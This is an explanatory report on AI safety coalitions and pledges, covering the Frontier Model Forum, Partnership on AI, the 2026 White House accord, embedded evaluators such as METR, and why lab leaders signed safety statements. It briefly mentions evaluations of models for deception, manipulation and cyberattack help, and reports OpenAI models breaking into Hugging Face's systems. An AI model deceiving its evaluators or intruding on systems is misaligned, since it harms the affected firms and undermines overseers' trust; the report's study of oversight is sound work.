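# Corporate participation in AI safety coalitions and its effect on lab safety practice

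## What are AI safety coalitions, and what would count as an effect on a lab?

An AI safety coalition is a standing group, partnership, trade body or joint pledge on AI safety that companies or their staff join by choice. AI researchers and companies have joined such coalitions since the mid-2010s. Some consist of a single signed sentence, while others have offices, budgets and membership criteria. Most organisers hope that companies will train, test and release their models more carefully if they talk to each other, make public promises and allow outside scrutiny. It is hard to establish whether this happens, because the companies most willing to join may be those that were already careful.

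Labs have a reason to act jointly on safety because they compete. A lab that spends two extra months testing a model may lose customers to a rival that does not, so each lab has a reason to test less than it would if every lab held back. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, calls this danger a race to the bottom and lists things labs could do together to avoid it. They could test each other's models, report accidents and near misses to each other, pool computing power for safety work, or agree to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Competition law complicates these measures because an agreement between rivals to hold back a product can look like a cartel restricting output. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter labs from cooperating even where the legal worry is unfounded.

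### The actors

In this report, a lab is a company that develops the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. People in the field call these models frontier AI. Because the most capable models change over time, a coalition whose membership depends on the term needs a working definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as any general-purpose model that outperforms, on standard benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities, every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

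*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023) separates established technology giants (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) from AI labs (OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection). The two groups overlap, since Google owns DeepMind, Meta trains its own models, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested in labs and sell them computing power. The distinction still matters for incentives, because AI is one business among several for a company like Amazon and nearly the whole business of a company like Anthropic.

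Safety nonprofits work outside the companies. Some campaign or do research, and others, such as METR, act as third-party evaluators that test a lab's models or review its safety work. Philanthropic funders pay for much of this work. One of the largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Governments act as conveners. Without passing a law, they can invite chief executives to a summit, draft a text and ask for signatures.

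### Five ways for a company to take part

The easiest way to participate is to sign a statement. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published one sentence declaring that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed. Signing such a statement requires only a name and a willingness to defend the wording to journalists. The signers did not promise to do anything differently at work. A signer can also withdraw by asking for removal, or just stop mentioning the statement, and risks at most some embarrassment.

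Companies can also join a mixed body, whose members include universities and civil-society groups. The main example is the Partnership on AI, which six technology companies launched in 2016. Members are expected to contribute staff time and listen to critics in person, and corporate members also contribute some money. A company that resigns loses its seat and may attract some bad press.

An industry-only body has no critics among its members, and its entry conditions can be stricter. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a company to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The company must also publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must have a review process that can delay or suspend a release, support outside safety research, and help fund the association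 for at least three years. In return, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, members exchange warnings about likely attackers and methods of attack, and about capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. The public criteria contain no penalty for quitting early, though a company that quit would presumably lose the warnings. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published in September 2026, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a standards body of their own, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027.

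On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge brokered by the government. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole arrangement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding, but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A company that broke or abandoned it would therefore face no formal penalty, though it might face political consequences, depending on how much the administration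 of the day cared.

The most demanding form of participation is giving outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools roughly similar to those of the company's own risk-assessment staff. This makes METR an embedded assessor, meaning a third-party evaluator whose staff work inside a lab with continuing access to internal information. METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

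Access varies a good deal between agreements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit Transluce described its part as six weeks on site, reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation. This is real inside access, but it is limited to a fixed period and a defined subject.

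The weak point of the arrangement is that a lab can leave it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, partly because it has no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw at will. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, citing METR's own acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The point about authority is formally correct, since a lab can dismiss its evaluator in a way that a bank cannot dismiss its government examiner. But a lab that did so would have to explain itself in public, and the evaluator could publish its own account. Nobody yet knows how much that would deter a company in a hurry.

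### Commitment, disclosure and practice

Any of these five forms might change what a company promises, does or publishes. Much confusion about coalitions comes from treating evidence of one of these as evidence of another. A commitment is a company's public statement of what it will do about safety. Practice is what the company does in training, testing, securing and releasing its models, whether or not outsiders hear of it. Disclosure is what the company publishes about its practice.

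A company can commit to a safeguard, practise it or disclose it without doing the other two. For example, a company might promise to test every major model for dangerous abilities before release, then run short of time before a launch, skip the tests and publish nothing. It has made only a commitment. Another company might promise nothing but test thoroughly, and keep the results private because they would help an attacker. It has only the practice. A third might never promise tests, publish a favourable account of its testing programme, and then release a model without running the tests. It has only disclosure.

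Even a company with all three may not be doing what a reader imagines. In July 2023, seven companies promised the Biden White House to carry out red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities. Ee and O'Brien noticed that the companies had not explained how the results would affect decisions to release a model, or made clear whether outside experts would get the final version or an earlier one that might still change. A lab could test an early version, publish the results, release a different version on schedule, and claim with some justification that it had kept its promise.

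A lab's practice can also differ from its promises. On the day OpenAI's president signed the 2026 accord, The New York Times published a report based on company emails. According to Duball's summary, OpenAI executives had called for faster model testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks, months before the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings. The emails are evidence of a problem in the company's practice that a reader of its commitments alone would have missed.

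Researchers who want to compare many companies rarely have emails, so they measure disclosure. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the 2023 promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 signers on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point for an indicator only if its documents showed that it had met it. Seven of the 16 got the point for internal red-teaming. The other nine may have tested nothing, or may have tested every model and published too little about it, but they scored zero either way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that, apart from the promise on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish such evidence.

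If a coalition persuades its members to write up tests they were already running, their scores rise but their models are no safer. The write-ups may still be useful, since other labs can copy them and critics can look for flaws in them. Embedded assessors can avoid this problem by inspecting a lab's practice directly without requiring full disclosure, provided that the public trusts them. Anthropic argues that some safety information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, and that evaluators with deep access can examine it and publish their conclusions.

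### The selection effect

Suppose someone could measure safety practice directly, on a scale from 0 to 100, for companies inside and outside a coalition. The figures below are invented.

| | Before members joined | After members joined | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Non-members | 30 | 40 | +10 |
| Gap | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Suppose labs that join a coalition rise from 60 to 70 on a measure of safety practice, while labs that don't join rise from 30 to 40. Someone who saw only the later scores may well credit the coalition with the 30-point gap, but that gap existed before anyone joined. Both groups may have improved because customers had begun to ask about safety or because testing tools had become cheaper. If members would have improved by the same amount without the coalition, joining had no effect. If members had instead reached 80 while non-members reached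 40, the same reasoning would give an effect of 10 points, still far below the 40-point gap in the later scores.

A selection effect is a difference between members and non-members that existed before the members joined. There are good reasons to expect one in AI safety. The Frontier Model Forum requires companies to have a safety record before they join, so its members should already look better than other companies when they enter. The first companies to sign a pledge may also be those that find it easiest to keep. Wang and colleagues found that companies that signed the White House commitments in the first round scored higher than later signers. They acknowledge that the first group had slightly longer to publish documents, but suspect that its business practices already fit the commitments better.

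### What would show influence

More convincing statistical evidence would follow the table's logic by comparing the change after a company joins with the change over the same period at similar companies that did not join. Wang and colleagues measured only once, at the end of 2024, so their data cannot separate the two explanations. They recommend that companies report within months of a pledge what they did about each promise, and whether they would have acted differently without it.

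Comparing coalition members with similar non-members is difficult because only a handful of companies build frontier models, and most of them have joined a coalition. Non-members may also adopt a standard that a coalition publishes, in which case both groups improve and the comparison misses the coalition's effect. And a company may improve its safety process in order to qualify for membership. Because that improvement comes before the joining date, it looks as if the coalition merely attracted a safer company, even though the coalition caused the improvement.

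Minutes, internal memos, successive drafts of a policy and the recollections of people who were in the meeting can fill some of these gaps by linking a decision to a coalition. They may show, for example, that managers had scheduled a release, received a warning through the coalition, and then delayed the release, citing the warning in a memo. A company's own announcement is weaker evidence, because crediting a pledge makes both the company and the pledge look good.

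Dates can help show whether a coalition led a lab to adopt a practice, as with OpenAI's embedded evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord of 29 September. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, had already pledged on 12 September to embed evaluators with employee-level access, in response to a similar pledge from Anthropic. The idea therefore cannot have come from the accord, and Anthropic's public pledge is a more likely source. Mowshowitz adds that the programme OpenAI announced in November falls short of Altman's pledge. The accord requires signers to have only an independent outside auditor or evaluator, so it may have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet.

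## Why did industry researchers and lab leaders join AI safety groups and sign their statements?

The first AI safety groups had almost no members from industry. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) traces organised work on the subject to two small institutes. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Both men asked what would happen if machines far more intelligent than people pursued goals that people did not share. They had a few donors but little standing among the people who built AI systems. Even Martin Rees, an astronomer who took catastrophic risks seriously, placed the best-known people predicting runaway machine intelligence on the "visionary fringe", or beyond it.

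### How safety circles reached DeepMind

An early link between these circles and a future lab came from a search for money. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, who was about to found DeepMind, spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI funded by the investor Peter Thiel. *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine investigation by Hodson, reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted one minute with Thiel. DeepMind later raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Thiel was not an advocate of caution, having told the previous year's summit that his biggest fear was that advanced AI would take too long to arrive.

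Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in DeepMind to get a hearing for AI safety. In a 2015 talk to AI researchers, he recalled approaching Demis Hassabis at a conference in early 2011. The conversation led to an investment and a seat on DeepMind's board. Tallinn called this approach "invest-to-be-heard", because owning shares let him hang around a start-up's kitchen and talk about AI safety to anyone who would listen. His fund ended up with about 1% of the company, according to a correction he posted to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

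### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* relayed reports that the sellers had made an ethics board a condition of the deal. Three years later, Tallinn told The Guardian that, to the best of his knowledge, Google had not made the highest offer, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board. If he is right, the founders gave up money for outside oversight, which is better evidence of sincerity than signing a statement. But Tallinn said he did not know the details of the negotiations, and Google also offered DeepMind a lot of computing power.

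According to Hodson's source, a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement would give the board control of DeepMind's core technology if the company ever built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do intellectual tasks as well as a person. A second source said that all three founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sat on the board. DeepMind would not tell The Guardian who the other members were or what they discussed. In January 2016, Hassabis told a reporter that the board had met and that its main purpose so far was to educate its own members.

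One safety board meeting, held at Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, seems to have gone badly. *Book review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, quotes Mallaby's account of it. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans and then backed a rival, OpenAI. Hassabis had hoped to bring the best AI developers into a single careful team, and felt that the two men had double-crossed him.

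*What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Google's parent company had ended talks about giving DeepMind more independence. Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Hassabis later lost faith in such boards. *williamkiely's Shortform* quotes a passage from Mallaby's book in which Hassabis says that a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". In 2026 the DeepMind researcher Alex Turner resigned after failing to stop Google from letting the US military use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* calls this a cautionary tale, because Hassabis had sold the company on condition that nothing like this would happen.

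No public record shows that the original board stopped or changed a project. It may have done so privately, since DeepMind kept the board's work secret. But a board is a weak safeguard when outsiders cannot see what it does and the parent company can replace it, even if its founders take it seriously.

### Puerto Rico and a letter that was easy to sign

The Future of Life Institute was the first group to bring a large part of the industry into discussions of AI safety. Its founders in 2014 included the physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn, and the doctoral student Victoria Krakovna. From 2 to 5 January 2015 it held a private conference in San Juan. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific organising committee of eleven, five of them from industry: DeepMind's three founders, Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Tallinn told the audience that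 DeepMind had been instrumental in organising the event.

The organisers admitted no journalists and applied the Chatham House Rule, under which nobody may attribute remarks to a speaker without permission. A Google researcher could therefore wonder aloud whether the company's work might end badly without seeing the remark reported in the press. The programme mixed uncontroversial subjects with embarrassing ones. It included a session on jobs, another on law with Google's general counsel Kent Walker on the panel, and "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", where Bostrom and Musk spoke and Legg joined the discussion. The afternoons had more than two hours free for talk on the beach.

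An open letter followed on 11 January. According to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, the first seventy or so signers included Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, about half a dozen other Google staff, Horvitz, and both founders of the AI start-up Vicarious.

The wording explains much of this success. The signers recommended "expanded research" to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", which they explained as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Companies already want this from the systems they sell. The text mentions "potential pitfalls" but not extinction or superintelligence, and it emphasizes the possible end of disease and poverty. It contains no deadline and no demand to stop or delay anything. Lawyers, economists and security engineers could all find their own subject in the attached research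 priorities.

The letter's backers also reassured readers about timing. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), the Cambridge centre's director, wrote in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* that most experts thought human-level AI was at least decades away. A lab employee could therefore sign without implying that the employer's current work was dangerous. The drawback of such wide agreement was that nobody could later use the letter to show that a company had broken its word.

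Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research. In July 2015 it awarded about $7 million to 37 teams, mostly at universities and nonprofits. Some of the money came from the funder then called Open Philanthropy. In January 2017 the institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California. Participants adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Yann LeCun of Facebook signed. One principle said that teams building AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. This went further than the 2015 letter because it concerned how labs behave towards each other, but the participants set no standards and gave nobody the job of checking whether labs followed the principle.

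### Two statements in 2023

In March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the institute published a much more demanding letter, calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Under the proposal, the pause would be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and governments would impose a moratorium if labs could not arrange the pause quickly. More than 50,000 people signed within two months. Musk, Stability AI head Emad Mostaque and several DeepMind researchers signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

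Two months later, all three signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. It ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war but does not say who should reduce it or how.

| Text | What signers endorsed | What a lab would have to change | Some industry signers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open letter, January 2015 | More research on robust and beneficial AI | Nothing | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Horvitz |
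| Asilomar principles, 2017 | 23 general principles | Nothing specific | Hassabis, Sutskever, LeCun |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt to training beyond GPT-4 | Its plans for the next large model | Musk, Mostaque |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Extinction risk as a global priority | Nothing | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei |

The lab heads probably avoided the pause letter because of what it asked them to do. They were willing to talk about danger, since the statement they signed in May was more alarming. After ChatGPT's success, Hassabis had even warned against moving fast, in Time's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*. A chief executive who signed the letter would look like a hypocrite if he kept training and would fall behind if he stopped alone. The terms were especially bad for OpenAI, because its rivals could have kept working until they caught up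 with GPT-4. Musk, who had no leading lab at the time, signed the letter and announced a new lab, xAI, that July.

A lab head could also reasonably refuse to sign, believing that extinction was possible but that a six-month pause was unenforceable or too short to be useful. Many people who signed had the same doubts about the pause. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signers and received 37 contributions, 21 of them through interviews. Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. They wanted to slow the field, prompt regulators to act and make the public pay attention. The sample is small and self-selected, but it is enough to show that a signature is poor evidence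 of agreement with the letter.

### What individual researchers wanted

Some researchers and founders were worried about AI. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) wrote that they had for years been "standing up for the idea" that AI's safety and ethics deserved serious thought. Their later signatures are consistent with this. At least nine of the eleven people who organised the Puerto Rico conference also signed the extinction statement eight years later, including all five from industry. Suleyman was running a different company by then. People who express a view for that long, even as their jobs and prevailing opinion change, probably believe it.

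Worry about AI does not reliably lead to restraint, because a person who thinks a dangerous technology is inevitable and distrusts whoever is ahead has a sincere reason to speed up. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. He wrote that the answer was "almost definitely not" and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of emails from Musk's later lawsuit.

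Researchers also wanted to discuss the subject without ridicule. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, recalls in the panel discussion *Current Issues in AI Safety* that researchers in his field were "very hostile" to the idea when they first encountered it. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) quotes Oren Etzioni, head of a large AI institute in Seattle, calling fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". Tallinn saw early on that the arguments needed "reputational support", because influential people judged them by who made them. He helped found the Cambridge centre with Rees and the philosopher Huw Price, and joked that its main contribution was to answer the question "existential risks? says who?"

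A researcher who is privately worried may stay silent because colleagues appear unconcerned, and those colleagues may be silent for the same reason. A public list of prominent signatories lets them all see at once that others share their concern. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* describes one of its aims as creating "common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously.

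This motive fits junior researchers better than famous ones. Norvig and Stuart Russell had written the standard AI textbook, and Horvitz had co-chaired the main AI society's 2008–09 panel on the field's long-term future. Their reputations helped the subject, and they had little to gain in return. Research money, similarly, explains why academics joined better than why industry researchers did. Musk's grants gave academics a good reason to take up safety, and Tallinn told his audience that he and others were working to make more resources available, but a researcher at DeepMind did not need the grants. Hodson reports that the company spent £200 million on staff in 2017, more than twenty times Musk's whole gift.

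Other people joined or invested in order to change companies from within. Tallinn thought that his method worked, and cited as evidence that DeepMind and Vicarious, both of which he had invested in, had signed the 2015 letter. This is weak evidence, because signing required no sacrifice and DeepMind's founders had been involved in AI safety circles before he met them, so they might well have signed without him. His best story from the boardroom years suggests that the method didn't work. Over lunch, Hassabis showed him a video of DeepMind's program beating the Atari game Breakout with a trick that nobody had taught it. Tallinn was fascinated as a technologist and alarmed as a safety activist, since it looked to him like a toy version of how a disaster would begin. He does not say that anyone at DeepMind did anything differently as a result.

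Some outside signers of the pause letter hoped it would help labs be cautious. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, told Struckman and Kupiec that the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious." A manager who wants to delay a launch can point to a public demand for delay. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build AGI would let a group of researchers get in the way.

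### What their employers wanted

A company's reasons for letting its staff take part can differ from the staff's own. Most people signed as individuals, even when their job titles were listed. An employer may tolerate or encourage signing because it helps the company hire, improve its image or prepare for regulation.

Altman discussed both safety and hiring while planning OpenAI. He wrote to Musk in June 2015 that safety "should be a first-class requirement" of the new lab. In the same exchange, which the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduce, he added that Musk's public support would probably be "really helpful for recruiting" even if Musk could not give the project time. But Altman was counting on Musk's fame there, and the safety mission may have mattered less to recruits than he hoped. He also planned to offer a competitive salary and shares in Y Combinator's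 start-ups. At DeepMind, Hodson found that many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, which gave Hassabis some leverage over the parent company. This is evidence that a mission helps to keep staff, though safety was only part of DeepMind's mission.

Signing also brought publicity, and a good reputation was useful. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) lists thirteen outlets that covered the Future of Life Institute's first letter, from the BBC to Industry Week. DeepMind's review panel for its health projects, which met from 2016, is a good test of how much the company's public commitments were about image. Suleyman said that the panel's members would be unpaid and free to speak publicly. Panel member Mike Bracken left in December 2017, and people familiar with the matter told Hodson that he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to oversight.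 Its chair, Julian Huppert, disagreed, arguing that members' freedom to speak made the panel more radical than Bracken thought.

Concern for reputation, however, explains 2023 better than the early years. By 2023 the labs had products to sell and politicians were asking about them. In the early years, a company seeking good publicity would not have helped to organise a conference without journalists, or kept its ethics board so quiet that the public learned of it from a leak.

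The best document on regulation is again one of Altman's emails. In May 2015 he told Musk that the new lab would "aggressively support all regulation". In June he discussed a "regulation letter" that the two had evidently been planning. He advised waiting until the lab was under way, when he could present the letter as the result of his own thinking about what constraints the world needed. He expected more people to back it once it was out. So Altman was thinking about how public support for regulation would look, and when to offer it, months before OpenAI existed. The support may still have been sincere, since people also plan the timing of statements they believe in.

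In Puerto Rico, by contrast, there was little regulation to anticipate. Tallinn warned the researchers there that politics was "a very blunt instrument" whose side-effects usually outweigh its intended effects. The mood among lab leaders has since changed. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis now fears a "race to the bottom" among the top labs and wants regulation that can keep up with them. A lab head might say this out of fear of the technology or a wish to shape the rules, and only the company's lobbying over particular bills could show which motive is stronger.

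### Victoria Krakovna's route from the institute to DeepMind

Krakovna's career shows how several of these motives can combine. She was a doctoral student at Harvard, working between statistics and machine learning, when she read about AI risk on the forum LessWrong. In *Victoria Krakovna*, a profile by the Future of Life Institute, which she helped to found, she says that she became convinced AI safety was important and that this led to the institute's founding. She told the *Current Issues in AI Safety* panel that safety people and machine-learning people were "very separate communities" at that time, and that it took work just to get them to talk to each other.

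Meeting AI researchers at the events led the organiser to move her own thesis towards machine learning, and she ended up studying interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside a trained model. After her doctorate she joined DeepMind's safety team, citing supportive colleagues and freedom from teaching and grant applications. She also says that working in a lab lets researchers watch AI's abilities grow at close range, which informs safety research. Still, she doubted the value of the work, writing that it "could be very important or it could be absolutely useless".

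She already cared about safety before she joined DeepMind, so the lab did not have to persuade her. A nonprofit's events had helped her go from a worried student to a machine-learning researcher whom a lab wanted to hire. Her case is an example of a selection effect, and much of the influence on labs may have come about in this way.

None of this shows why DeepMind hired her. The company may have wanted safer systems, a good interpretability researcher, better relations with its critics, or all of these. Her two roles also stayed separate. The Future of Life Institute has listed her as a board member while she worked at DeepMind, and the interview *Victoria Krakovna on AGI Ruin* carries a notice that her views are not the company's. In May 2023 she and Hassabis both signed the extinction statement. She signed after a decade of work on the subject, and his signature also gave governments and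 customers information about Google DeepMind, whatever he felt privately.

### Did talk of extinction advertise the products?

Critics have long said that fear of future AI distracts people from the AI that already exists. The New Yorker reported in 2015 that many prominent researchers saw Bostrom's views as a distraction from AI's near-term benefits and moral dilemmas. In 2023 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others went further. They argued that saying chatbots may soon threaten humanity exaggerates what chatbots can do, which benefits the companies selling them. They said it also draws attention away from exploited workers, the unlicensed use of people's writing and the concentration of power in a few firms.

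The critics are right that the lab heads chose the statement that committed them to less. The chief executives' signatures can't refute the advertising theory, because a sincere executive and a cynical one would both have signed in May. Other evidence counts against it as a general explanation. Hassabis and Legg were raising AI risk in 2015, when DeepMind had no chatbot to sell. Geoffrey Hinton signed in 2023 after leaving Google, and hundreds of academics signed with no product to sell. Altman wrote about AI's dangers in private emails, although he was writing to a billionaire who was known to fear AI and whose support he wanted.

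The charge that warnings of catastrophe distract from more immediate harms is harder to settle, but those who wrote and signed these texts were often worried about both. The 2015 letter called for work on law and economics alongside technical safety. Signers of the pause letter told Struckman and Kupiec they were concerned about misinformation, job losses, environmental costs and the concentration of power. Journalists may still have emphasized catastrophe more than the signers did.

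### What the companies did afterwards

No lab announced a pause in response to the March 2023 letter. Reiner thought the companies had slowed down a little, but admitted that no one could know whether they would otherwise have gone faster. The extinction statement may have made it easier for seven companies to make their commitments to the White House two months later, by letting politicians treat the risk as a respectable concern. But the government was already in talks with the labs, and no published memo or draft links the statement to the commitments.

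DeepMind's safety team is a more solid change, though it exists partly because of what the company's founders already believed. Krakovna has worked there on tests of whether models can manipulate people, help with cyberattacks or reason about themselves. She says the results inform decisions about whether to release a model and how carefully.

The largest corporate change to come out of these circles was the founding of OpenAI. Musk and Sutskever both attended the Puerto Rico conference and were among the lab's founders that December. Musk has said that he backed it because Larry Page of Google was not taking AI safety seriously enough. In an email sent before the launch, which OpenAI later published, Altman offered Musk bylaws that would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and employment contracts for researchers that would refer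 to this rule. So the new lab began with a stronger safety promise than either the 2015 letter or the Asilomar principles contained. OpenAI was also DeepMind's first serious competitor, which gave DeepMind a reason to work faster.

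## Why did technology companies found the Partnership on AI, and what did it change?

Companies themselves became members of the Partnership on AI, whereas individuals signed the 2015 letter and the Asilomar principles, which placed no duties on their employers. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the partnership on 28 September 2016, and DeepMind took part alongside Google, its owner. Apple joined four months later, and the partnership counts it as a sixth founder.

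### Why rivals set up a common body

The idea for the partnership grew out of about a year of conversations between research scientists at the five companies, according to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016). Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, who had both helped organise the Puerto Rico conference, became co-chairs. In Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, Horvitz said that a company with slightly better algorithms gets much more attention, which drives the whole industry to work faster. Research on AI's social and ethical effects had not kept pace, which he gave as one reason for the partnership. He wanted a "fiercely independent" nonprofit with outsiders on its board.

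The founders also wanted the public to worry less. Ralf Herbrich, who represented Amazon, hoped the partnership would "improve customer trust". Horvitz and a doctoral student had analysed 30 years of New York Times articles and found that coverage of AI was mostly optimistic but worries about jobs and loss of control had grown. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, judged that the partnership was at least partly meant to defuse these concerns.

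A researcher could sincerely want both to reduce harm and to reassure people, but these aims call for different kinds of organisation. Reducing harm requires some way to find out whether members are causing any, while respectable members and useful publications may be enough to reassure people. The founders chose something closer to the second kind. Quartz's *Facebook, Google, Amazon, IBM, and Microsoft created a partnership* reproduces the partnership's tenets, the principles its members endorsed. Most of them begin with phrases such as "we will seek to" or "we strive to", so a company could hardly break them. The most definite one commits members to opposing AI that would violate human rights or international conventions. On launch day, Suleyman and Horvitz told journalists that the partnership was not a regulator and would not punish a company that violated its ethics.

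The founders also said at the launch that the partnership did not intend to lobby governments and that it would publish its guidance and details of its discussions and meetings.

In January 2017 the partnership appointed six directors from outside the founding companies, including Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, according to TechNewsWorld's *Apple Formally Joins High-Powered AI Partnership*. OpenAI was a nonprofit at the time, so a researcher from an AI lab held one of the seats meant to balance the companies. In May the partnership announced nearly two dozen more members, including Intel, eBay, Salesforce, Sony, OpenAI, the ACLU, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017) noted that several of the partnership's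 planned themes were close to the Asilomar principles, and raised the question of how much influence the civil-society groups would have when good practice conflicted with the companies' business interests.

### Who runs it, who pays and what members must do

The partnership's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from nonprofits. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, directors approve the strategy but do not decide what individual projects conclude, so a company's director cannot veto an unwelcome finding. The chair has always come from a founding company. Horvitz held the post until October 2023, when Partnership on AI (2023) announced that Jerremy Holland, Apple's director of AI research, would succeed him, with vice-chairs from the BBC and Meta.

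Corporate contributions made up 53% of revenue in the Partnership on AI's 2025 accounts, and philanthropic grants made up the other 47%. It is a small organisation, with revenue of $9.0 million, spending of $8.4 million and 28 employees in its US tax filing for 2024, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026). An earlier return lists 38 employees and revenue of $7.7 million for 2020.

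Organisations apply to join the partnership, and its board decides whether to admit them. Member companies must contribute money every year. The partnership's published rules do not require members to adopt its guidance, report whether they follow it or let anyone inspect their work. A company can therefore ignore the guidance and remain a member, probably facing at most disapproval from other members.

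### The guidance on deploying foundation models

Of the partnership's products, its guidelines for releasing foundation models are the closest to the labs' work. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models on which companies build products such as chatbots. The partnership formed a steering committee for the guidelines in December 2022. The committee included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta and the ACLU, according to Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility*. The partnership published a first version for public comment on 24 October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Experts from companies including Meta and Microsoft had helped with the guidelines (Partnership on AI, 2023).

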